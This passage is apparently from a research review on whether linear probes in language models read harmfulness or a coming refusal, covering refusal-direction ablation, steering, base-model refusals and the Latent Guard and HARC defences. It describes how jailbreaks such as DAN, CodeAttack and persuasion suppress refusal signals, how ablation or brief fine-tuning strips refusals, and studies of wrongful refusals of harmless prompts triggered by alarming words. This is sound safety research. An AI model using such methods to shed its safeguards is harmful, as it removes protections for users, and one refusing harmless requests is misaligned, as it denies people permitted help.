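A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier must therefore come from how the model's activations encode the information. The model has already partly interpreted the prompt, and a linear classifier can use the result.

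That work includes a lot besides judging harm. The text classifiers learned only from about 400 questions, so they could not connect "strangle" with "kill" if only one of these words appeared in training. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text that Python is software, that weeds are plants and that "coke" can be a drink. A probe can benefit from this knowledge without detecting a judgement of harm.

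Suppose the activations encoded only whether a question involves a real person who might suffer. That feature would distinguish a person from a Python process, a real theft from one in a video game, and a private individual from James Bond. It would work well on many of XSTest's prompt types, and a word counter could hardly compute it. But it would wrongly flag a question about legal ways to monitor someone online, which OR-Bench labels safe, and could miss a request for ways to damage the environment without consequences, which OR-Bench labels toxic. A probe that relied on this feature could clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest and lose much of its lead on OR-Bench, as three of the four probes did.

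XSTest labels prompts by whether a model should refuse them, so even a probe that classifies every prompt correctly might have found a feature that predicts whether a model should refuse, rather than one that represents harm itself.

### Stronger baselines

Sentence embeddings are a better baseline for a probe than word counts. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence, produced by a model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If a classifier using embeddings matched the probe, the probe's lead over word counts would be due to general information about meaning, which many language models provide. Tsatsos didn't include this comparison.

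In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes for a different concept, what a request requires of an AI agent. The probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They were trained on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,600 requests, and three text-based classifiers were trained on the same requests. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, which would happen by chance 12.5% of the time on the evenly balanced main test.

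| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes (four models) | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The requests with misleading wording contain a cue for the wrong answer. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes did much worse on these requests, but their lead over the best text-based classifier grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24.

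The E5 embeddings did no better than word counts overall, so general similarity of meaning, at least as E5 captures it, doesn't explain why the probes did better. But E5 is much smaller than the models in the study, and part of the difference may reflect how well each model processes language. A fairer test would use embeddings from a model of similar size.

For harm, even that test would be ambiguous if the embeddings did as well as the probe, because the embedding model might represent harm too. That result would show that the information isn't special to the chat model. If the probe did better, that would rule out one more explanation but wouldn't establish that the probe detects harm. Choo and colleagues also ran no causal test, so their results don't show whether the models use the information when they choose tools.

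### Probes that survive further training

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models made from it. Each of the four base models had two successors, an instruction-tuned model from its developer and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on examples prepared with its stronger R1 model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe to both successors without changing it.

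Instruction tuning changed the AUROC on XSTest by between −0.006 and +0.027, and distillation changed it by between −0.011 and +0.010. On OR-Bench, the AUROC rose by 0.011 to 0.053 in the instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning also rotated the harm direction by 17 to 34 degrees, and distillation rotated it by 31 to 35 degrees.

A little geometry makes this less surprising. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two averages are d′ spreads apart. Then

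AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the classes form equally round clouds, reading them along a direction that is off by an angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. The direction had turned by 35 degrees, so d′ should shrink to 1.71, for an AUROC of 0.89. The base model's probe actually scored 0.897. Even a large rotation should therefore cost little AUROC. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that new probes achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe ignores.

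The default threshold worked less well on the distilled models, where the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

To test whether the harm direction turns unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions. Like the harm direction, each was the difference between two average activations, but the prompts were split by labels unrelated to harm. The 35 ways of dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four gave one direction each. The other three directions split prompts by whether they begin with "How", whether any word after the first is capitalised, and whether their length is above the median.

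Distillation rotated the harm direction slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. It rotated the direction for prompt length more than the harm direction in every family. The harm direction therefore rotated by an ordinary amount. It largely survived, but directions for arbitrary groupings of prompts stayed about as close to their original positions, so persistence through further training doesn't show that a direction is important in the model.

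### When the information arises

A probe trained on a base model can use only what the model learned in pretraining. If the probe still works after instruction tuning, most of the information it uses must have arisen in pretraining. This fits the near-perfect separation that Llorente-Saguer found in base models. Probes for other kinds of information can also transfer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict base models' answers to questions about the attributes of occupations and other entities. For many attributes, the probes' predictions also tracked the answers that instruction-tuned models gave when jailbroken.

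Instruction tuning can still make the prompts easier to separate. On OR-Bench, a new probe trained on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.702 for a probe trained and tested on the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.752, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it fell slightly.

Linear separability also depends on the pretraining data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied when the training text began to include safety material, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten with explanations of the danger. Linear probes on the final layer separated safe from unsafe web text better when this material appeared earlier. The effect was strongest when the material included a special marker for potentially unsafe text. Since the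 final layer is used to predict the next token, the probes in that case may partly have detected the model's prediction of the marker.

Base models can also refuse requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and 3% of harmless ones. Recent pretraining data may contain chatbot transcripts, which could explain the refusals, but one of the three models, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. These models received the requests in a user-and-assistant format, whereas Tsatsos gave the models bare questions, which makes refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

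Tsatsos measured no model behaviour and ran no causal test, and a direction may transfer well for detecting harmful prompts but poorly for controlling what a model does. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in Llama-3.1-8B and another in its instruction-tuned version, each the difference in mean activations between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. Ablating the instruction-tuned model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction in it left refusals at 95%. In Olmo 3, by contrast, Pace and colleagues could increase refusals with directions from pretraining.

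The two directions in Du and colleagues' study had very little in common, yet Tsatsos found that the direction turned by only 24 degrees between the same two Llama models. Du and colleagues chose the token and layer at which a direction most affected refusals, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and chose the layer that best separated the prompts by label.

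## Whether the probe reads a coming refusal

Suppose a chat model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. A probe that predicts refusals perfectly but detects nothing about harm labels 980 prompts in each class correctly, so its accuracy as a harm detector is 98%. If it outputs 1 for a coming refusal and 0 otherwise, its AUROC is also 0.98, almost exactly the average for Llorente-Saguer's harm directions.

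With equally many harmful and harmless prompts, the accuracy of a perfect refusal predictor is

(r₁ + 1 − r₀) / 2

where r₁ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and r₀ the share of harmless ones. The better a model's safety training, the harder it is to tell a harm probe from a refusal probe by accuracy.

Refusals are also easy for a linear probe to detect because they tend to open with the same words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions accounted for about 1% of responses. A model's choice between two next words is a linear readout of its last layer, so some linear boundary at that layer and the last prompt token should separate prompts that lead to "I cannot" from most others, whatever the model's reason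 for refusing.

### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence that a single direction controls refusals comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they ablated this direction, refusals nearly vanished. In Llama-3 8B, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

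Showing that a direction affects what the model does is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. But researchers calculate harm and refusal directions the same way, and may call the result a harm direction if they use it to classify prompts and a refusal direction if they use it to change responses.

Arditi and colleagues also filtered their prompts by whether the model refused them, so the labels for harm and refusal coincided. Suppose the first number in a model's activations is 1 if the request is harmful, and the second is 1 if the model is about to refuse. In the opening example, the harmful prompts average (1, 0.98) and the harmless ones (0, 0.02), so the difference between the averages is (1, 0.96). If the experimenter keeps only refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, the difference is (1, 1). Harm and refusal then get equal weight, and adding more prompts of the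 same kind would not change that.

Ablating (1, 1) from a refused harmful prompt sets both numbers to 0. This would stop refusals whether the model's later layers used the second number or computed whether to refuse from the first. Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by their effect on refusals, so the chosen direction certainly influences refusal. But a direction that represents harm would also pass that test if it led to refusal. They acknowledge that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent harm or danger.

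An accurate harm probe at the last prompt token may be detecting the model's refusal state, and the refusal direction may partly be a harm direction. Llorente-Saguer measured a 73-degree angle between two harm directions, but the angle doesn't show which one represents harm and which represents refusal.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Chat models also decline harmless requests, which they may do because they lack information or can't do what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used such refusals to test whether all refusals share a direction. They built eleven sets of prompts that Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B should not simply answer. Six sets cover safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, unanswerable,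 beyond the model's abilities or addressed to the model as though it were a person. The last covers refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each set, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless, answered prompts from the average on refused ones.

They then steered each model with each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model normally refused. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. Results in the other two models were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

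So a direction computed without any harmful prompts can still make a model refuse. A direction that controls refusals therefore does not necessarily represent harmfulness, even if it was computed using harmful prompts.

The directions did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma refused a question about robbing an old lady, saying it was "not capable of stealing money". A language model classified all of Gemma's refusals under this direction as citing Gemma's limitations, and all of those under the direction from a general set of unsafe prompts as citing safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under both directions.

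The eleven directions were not parallel. Their cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular, whereas directions from different samples of the same set had cosines of about 0.95 or more. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and that alone can produce a cosine of 0.5. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless prompts are equally far apart, they form a triangle with angles of 60 degrees, which have a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 therefore does not show that each direction is part refusal and part reason for refusing. The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common.

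In an ablation test, Joad and colleagues pooled the prompts from all eleven sets that each model normally refused and counted how many it stopped refusing after they removed a direction. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions changed at most 4% of refusals, and the other changed 14%. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets changed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The paper's text reports that removing a safety direction made refusals of unsafe prompts collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, where the general safety direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals although most of the prompts concerned safety or content policy. If the pooled results are right, removing one refusal direction can leave other traces of refusal for a probe to read.

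Another comparison counts against the view that the probe reads only a coming refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction in Gemma from harmless prompts alone, subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. Its cosine with the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, was about 0.10. Both contrasts involve refusal, so the two directions should be nearly parallel if refusal dominated them. The cosine was higher, at 0.39, with XSTest prompts as the reference. Wrongly refused prompts are rare and often concern unusual topics, and their direction was less stable than the usual one, so the low cosine partly reflects what those prompts were about.

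### How much one word can do

Alarming words can cause refusals by themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether a probe reads harm or a coming refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this effect in eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They added one harm-related word to the end of prompts that the models had at least sometimes answered. The word had nothing to do with the request, but refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In one of the Qwen models, refusals rose by about 30 points even on prompts where the model, in a separate chat, could reliably name the word that didn't belong.

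Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

They then looked for the internal change behind this. They paired 24 harm words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and appended both words of each pair to 96 prompts. For prompt p and pair w, they computed

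D(p, w) = h(p with the harm word) − h(p with the neutral word)

where h is the activation just before the model's reply. The subtraction removes most of what the original prompt contributes. The average of D over prompts and pairs gives a single direction. On new prompts with new words, 95% of the differences pointed the same way along it, and larger shifts went with larger increases in refusal.

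Steering confirmed that the direction influences refusals. Adding it to unmodified prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting it from prompts with an inserted harm word undid 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Random directions of the same length moved refusals by at most 2 points.

The experimenters found this direction by comparing only words, without using refusal labels or contrasting harmful and harmless requests, yet it controls refusals. A harm direction derived from AdvBench and Alpaca could easily contain the same component, since harmful prompts include more of these words. If adding that harm direction to the activations increased refusals, an experimenter might conclude that the model acts on a judgement of harm, when part of the effect came from the model's response to particular words.

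However, the inserted words may change the request's meaning. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues appended strongly alarming words to harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The model may have classified the request as more harmful, reasonably or not.

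Adding words that lower refusals is a cleaner way to separate refusal from harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 71,583 words moved one model's activations along the direction. Sexual terms and slurs were at one end, and words describing a writing style, like "poetic" and "whimsical", were at the other. Appending one of the style words to a harmful prompt reduced refusals by 19 points on average compared with a neutral word, and the model generally carried out the request in that style. A whimsical style hardly makes dangerous instructions safer, so if a harm probe's score fell along with the refusals, the probe would probably be responding to something closer to refusal than to harm.

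Where the probe reads the activations also matters. At the inserted word, 70% to 88% of the difference between the harm word and its neutral twin was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted refusals. Just before the reply, the part shared by all the harm words was larger than the part specific to each. A probe at the last prompt token is therefore more likely to pick up the model's inclination to refuse than one that reads the words as they occur.

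### Accurate probes on models that seldom refuse

If probes only detected refusals, they should do worse on models that refuse less. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* has the data to test this. It trained two variants of the base model Llama-3-8B, each on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. One variant learned to answer the harmful instructions with stock refusal phrases, and the other learned to explain the danger of the particular request.

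The three models responded differently to the 520 AdvBench prompts, but probes separated a sample of them from Alpaca prompts equally well in all three models. The third column of the table uses the formula from the start of this section to show how accurately a perfect refusal predictor would separate the two sets of prompts if the model refused AdvBench prompts at the rate shown and never refused an Alpaca prompt.

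| Model | AdvBench prompts refused | Perfect refusal predictor | Actual probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 224 (43%) | 72% | about 99.7% |
| Stock refusals | 315 (61%) | 80% | about 99.7% |
| Explanations | 352 (68%) | 84% | about 99.7% |

The probes were far too accurate to be reading only whether the model would refuse. The gap between their accuracy and that of a perfect refusal predictor is probably even larger for the base model, because the grader counted any response that failed to provide the harmful content as a refusal, and base models often ramble. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged 92.5% of the base model's responses unsafe. If only the remaining 39 were real refusals, a perfect refusal predictor would classify 54% of the prompts correctly as harmful or harmless.

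None of this shows that the probes detected harm, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. The paper concludes only that safety training preserves a readable difference between the two sets of prompts. It does not infer that the model contains a causal harm detector or that the difference determines the model's responses.

Two results from earlier sections are also evidence that the probes do not read a coming refusal. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in models without the refusal direction as in models with it. The probes in *False Sense of Security* missed more than half of the AdvBench prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses nearly all such requests. A probe that read a coming refusal should have flagged those prompts, provided the experimenters took the activations from a point where the refusal had already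 formed.

### What base models' refusals can explain

Base models are an imperfect comparison because they sometimes refuse too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. By the formula, a perfect refusal predictor would reach about 73% accuracy on the base models and 94% on the chat models. A probe on a base model could therefore be partly reading a coming refusal, but base models refuse too rarely for that to explain near-perfect accuracy.

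The refusal rate of a base model also depends heavily on how the prompt is presented. A commenter on the post was suspicious of "base" models whose developers don't fully disclose their training, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. In a follow-up check, Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. With a short introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos gave base models only the prompts themselves, without setting up an assistant that could refuse them.

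These numbers are consistent with a weaker version of the refusal explanation, in which the probe might detect how likely the model is to refuse, even when it goes on to answer. Suppose a model refuses each harmful prompt with a probability of 20% and each harmless one with a probability of 0.1%. It will answer most of the harmful prompts, but the log-odds of refusal are −1.4 for harmful prompts and −6.9 for harmless ones. A probe that reads this quantity separates the classes perfectly.

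There is some evidence that base models already lean toward refusing harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction from a chat model also separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model. Kissane and colleagues increased refusals in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B by adding the chat model's direction, and almost eliminated them by ablating it. They conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism.

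LLaMA 1 7B, which predates ChatGPT, behaved differently. Adding the refusal direction still made the base model refuse more often, but ablating it did not stop the refusals that the model produced on its own, so those refusals must have depended at least partly on something else. Kissane and colleagues suggest that several directions may be involved, and caution that the model's general weakness could also explain the difference.

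## Harmfulness and refusal measured at different tokens

Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so only the exceptions can show whether a probe detects harmfulness or an upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such exceptions and concluded that models encode harmfulness as a concept distinct from refusal. Their paper is the best evidence so far for that claim because they also tested it by steering.

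The researchers studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. When they left out the formatting symbols that follow the user's text, the models refused far fewer of the same harmful requests. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at these symbols, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the last instruction token, which ends the user's text, with the last prompt token, which is one of the formatting symbols. The model can use every word of the request at both tokens.

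### Four groups of prompts

The researchers sorted plain prompts, with no jailbreak templates, by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The two groups in which the model behaved as intended, refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, served as reference clusters. For any other prompt, one can then compute

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₀)

where h is the prompt's activation, c₁ is the centre of the refused harmful prompts and c₀ is the centre of the accepted harmless ones. A positive s means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful cluster.

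If the activations are organised by harm, harmful prompts that the model accepts should have a positive s, and harmless prompts that it refuses should have a negative s. If the activations are organised by refusal, the signs should be reversed. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns, at different tokens.

| Group | At the last instruction token | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
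| Refused harmless | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

The researchers also tested the other closing symbols and the tokens just before them. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, the last instruction token was the only one that put both groups on the side predicted by harmfulness in every model.

A probe that detects an upcoming refusal should give low scores to harmful prompts that the model accepts, so the results at the last instruction token are strong evidence that a probe there does not detect refusal. The results also suggest that a probe at the last prompt token, where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction, may mostly detect refusal even if it was trained on prompts labeled "harmful" and "harmless".

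Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. The angle by itself is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. A model computes different things at different tokens, so it might encode a single concept along different directions at the two positions.

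### What the clusters leave open

The prompts in the two unusual groups may not be typical. A model with good safety training accepts few plainly harmful requests, so the ones it accepts may be borderline or oddly worded. The comparison is also weak evidence, because a prompt almost halfway between the two clusters still counts as closer to one of them. But the same prompts are closer to one cluster at the first token and to the other at the second, and being atypical doesn't alone explain that change.

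Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which the clusters don't rule out. The activations at the last prompt token may still be organised by harm, with the model having misclassified these particular prompts. It would then accept some harmful requests because it had come to treat them as harmless, and refuse some harmless ones for the opposite reason. The activations at the last instruction token would encode a first assessment of harm, and those at the last prompt token a revised one.

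These results also do not fully rule out wording as the explanation. Harmless prompts that a model refuses often contain alarming words, so a probe that detects such words should group them with the harmful prompts. At the last instruction token, they were closer to the other harmless prompts, which is evidence against that version of the explanation. But if the accepted and refused harmful prompts came from the same collections, they would share other features, such as sentence form, and any of these could place them in the same cluster whether or not the model represents harm.

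### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues first added each direction to the activations of harmless prompts, and both directions made the models refuse. Counting refusals therefore can't distinguish the two directions, since a model could refuse because it now classifies the request as harmful or because the added direction triggers a refusal directly.

They designed the reply inversion task to make these two explanations predict different words. It works as follows.

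1. The experimenter puts the request into a sentence about what the user wants, such as making a cake.
2. A question follows: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'".
3. The experimenter runs the model without steering. It should answer "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
4. The experimenter runs it again with the harm direction or the refusal direction added, and checks whether the answer changes.

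"Certainly" typically begins a compliant response, and "No" resembles the start of a refusal. Here "Certainly" means that the request is harmful, so the words' usual association with harm is reversed. The table gives the answers in the examples from Zhao and colleagues' slides.

| Request | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
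| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

On harmless prompts, adding the harm direction changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it as "No". The researchers conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgement of the request and that the refusal direction mainly triggers words that express refusal.

A simplified example shows why this test is more informative than counting refusals. Suppose that adding a direction changes the model's judgement of harm by H and its tendency to use refusal words by R. An increase in either makes the model more likely to refuse an ordinary request, so the number of refusals depends on H + R. In the inversion task, a higher judgement of harm favours "Certainly" and a stronger tendency to use refusal words favours "No", so the answer depends on H − R.

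Suppose the model answers "Certainly" when its score is above zero, and the cake prompt starts at −2 and the bomb prompt at 2. A pure harm direction with H = 3 adds 3 to the score, so the cake prompt moves to 1 and the model answers "Certainly". A pure refusal direction with R = 3 subtracts 3, so the cake prompt moves to −5, the bomb prompt moves to −1, and the model answers "No" to both. The two directions have opposite effects on the answer, even though they have the same effect on refusals.

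The answer on the cake prompt could have stayed "No" because the refusal direction had no effect. The bomb example shows that the direction does have an effect, since it makes the model call a bomb harmless. This is evidence against the idea that the last prompt token merely carries a revised assessment of the request, because adding "harmful" to that assessment should not make the model judge the request less harmful.

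### Whether "No" is a refusal

A LessWrong reader, jamies, objected that "No" in this task is an answer to the question, whereas a model that refuses would decline to answer. If steering with the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it hasn't caused a real refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction controls refusal. jamies added that this doesn't affect the main result, which is that steering with the harm direction changes the response to "Certainly".

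One of the researchers partly accepted the point. The "refusal rate" in their chart of this experiment is the rate of "No" answers, and the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. The direction may trigger refusal words directly, without representing a decision to decline. When jamies asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the researcher expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

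The objection weakens the evidence about the refusal direction. In the simplified model, a mixed direction with H = 1 and R = 4 changes the score by −3, as the pure refusal direction does. It would produce "No" for both the cake and the bomb even though it also raises the judgement of harm. The experiment therefore shows that the refusal direction pushes towards "No" more strongly than towards "harmful", but the direction could still contain information about harm. Neutral answers, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would largely remove the push towards "No" and give a cleaner test.

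Adding the harm direction to ordinary requests made the models refuse. If the direction only made affirmative words more likely, the models should have complied more readily. It is harder to rule out that the direction represents general alarm rather than harmfulness. A model that processes a request for a cake recipe as though it were full of threatening words might well refuse it and also answer that it could cause harm.

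Zhao and colleagues asked only the first question in the table, but the other questions could help tell these explanations apart. The table shows how a model steered with the harm direction should answer each question about the cake under each explanation.

| Question, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no | If the direction carries a judgement of harm | If it carries general alarm | If it favours affirmative words |
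|---|---|---|---|
| Could this prompt cause harm? | "Certainly" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Is this prompt safe to answer? | "No" | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Does this prompt contain violent words? | "No" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |

Alarm and judged harm may not be fully separable in a model, and steering can push activations into states that no real prompt produces. Still, the inversion result is much better evidence for a harm representation than a probe's accuracy, because steering along a direction fitted to prompt labels changed the model's answer to a question about harm.

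### A detector for prompts the model accepts

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a prompt by its activation at the last instruction token. They compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that included jailbreaks, which add a strange-looking suffix, wrap the request in a template or try to persuade the model to answer. They report that Latent Guard on Qwen2 classified 75% of the persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

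The model had not refused these prompts, so a detector that only picked up whether the model was about to refuse should have missed most of them. The 75% therefore supports the claim that the activations carry other information too. Persuasion also changes much of a request's wording, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the style of plain harmful prompts.

The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative about harm. All the persuasion prompts are harmful, so a detector could score well on them by flagging any long text that argues for something. Ruling this out requires testing harmless requests that use the same kinds of argument. The researchers tested harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused, and Latent Guard did well on those too, but those prompts were plain requests. Llama Guard's low score may also be partly due to a strict threshold.

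Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for only some of them. They describe the cases where it stayed strong as the model internally recognising harm but not refusing. A more cautious description is that the activations still resemble those of refused harmful prompts at one token but no longer do at another.

The paper also reports that harm directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This could mean that models represent several kinds of harm separately, or that the harm directions partly reflect the prompt's topic.

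### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' behaviour but left the harm signal at the last instruction token largely the same. Latent Guard can therefore keep working after an attacker has trained the model to stop refusing. (The LessWrong summary mistakenly describes the fine-tuned models as still treating the harmful instructions as "harmless".)

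The harm direction's survival after fine-tuning is further evidence against interpreting it as a signal of a coming refusal, since such a signal should disappear when the refusals do. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a concept of harm. Fine-tuning doesn't change the text of the prompts, so a direction that tracks their wording could also survive. Tsatsos found that even directions for arbitrary groupings of prompts persisted through further training about as well as the harm direction.

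Zhao and colleagues write that the fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' internal signals for both harmfulness and refusal. If the refusal signal survived in models that no longer refused, it can't simply reflect what the model is about to do. The fine-tuning may have changed how later stages of the model turn that signal into words. A probe trained to predict refusal could then keep scoring prompts highly after the model had stopped refusing, so high scores after fine-tuning would be weaker evidence that a probe detects harmfulness rather than refusal.

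### Harm and refusal during the response

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the tokens of the model's reply. They worked mainly with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at one of the closing symbols, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

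The similarity between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama, they were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, between about 20 and 28. At layer 12, the harm and refusal directions from both the prompt and the reply lay close to a single axis. An experimenter might therefore conclude that the model has one safety concept after looking only at layer 12, but two after looking only at layer 27.

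Their directions for the reply come from comparisons that hold either harm or refusal roughly constant. Averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, they computed

reply harm direction = harmful replies − benign replies

reply refusal direction = refusals − harmful replies

and scaled each to length 1. Both kinds of reply in the first line comply with the request, so a coming refusal can't account for the difference. The second line compares refusing and complying with harmful requests, so the request's harmfulness largely cancels out. At layer 27, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply remained aligned, as did the two refusal directions, while directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

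This independent comparison supports the separation, but it has two weaknesses. Harmful and benign replies also differ in topic and vocabulary, and the researchers obtained the harmful replies by ablating the prompt's refusal direction. If they also left the ablation on while recording the activations, the two refusal directions would partly align automatically, because one side of the subtraction would lack the ablated direction.

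They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama. DAN prompts, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. With PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, the refusal signal was active and the harm signal was negative, yet the model complied, so an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. During the reply, both signals became strong for DAN and PAIR but only moderate for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues infer that models can recognise harmful content while writing it even if they failed to recognise the request as harmful.

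The training method they built on this, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), teaches the model to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. For the prompt, it adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and m is a target. If m were 0.5 and a jailbreak gave cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4, and training would push up only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the method penalises positive values of either cosine. Similar terms apply to the reply, alongside training on written refusals and a term that keeps the model's behaviour on benign prompts close to the original.

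The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Wrongful refusals on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama. CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop, and its success rate in Llama fell from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal, so it can do little when that signal is almost absent. An attacker with access to the weights could undo the protection with roughly 160 harmful training examples.

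Better defences don't show what the directions represent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered Llama's average attack success rate to 15.7%, but caused many more wrongful refusals. That baseline lacked the term that preserves behaviour on benign prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of HARC's advantage comes from coupling harm and refusal.

### The identity of the last token

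The last instruction token differs from prompt to prompt, so a harm direction computed there may reflect how the prompts end, such as whether they end in a full stop, rather than their harmfulness.

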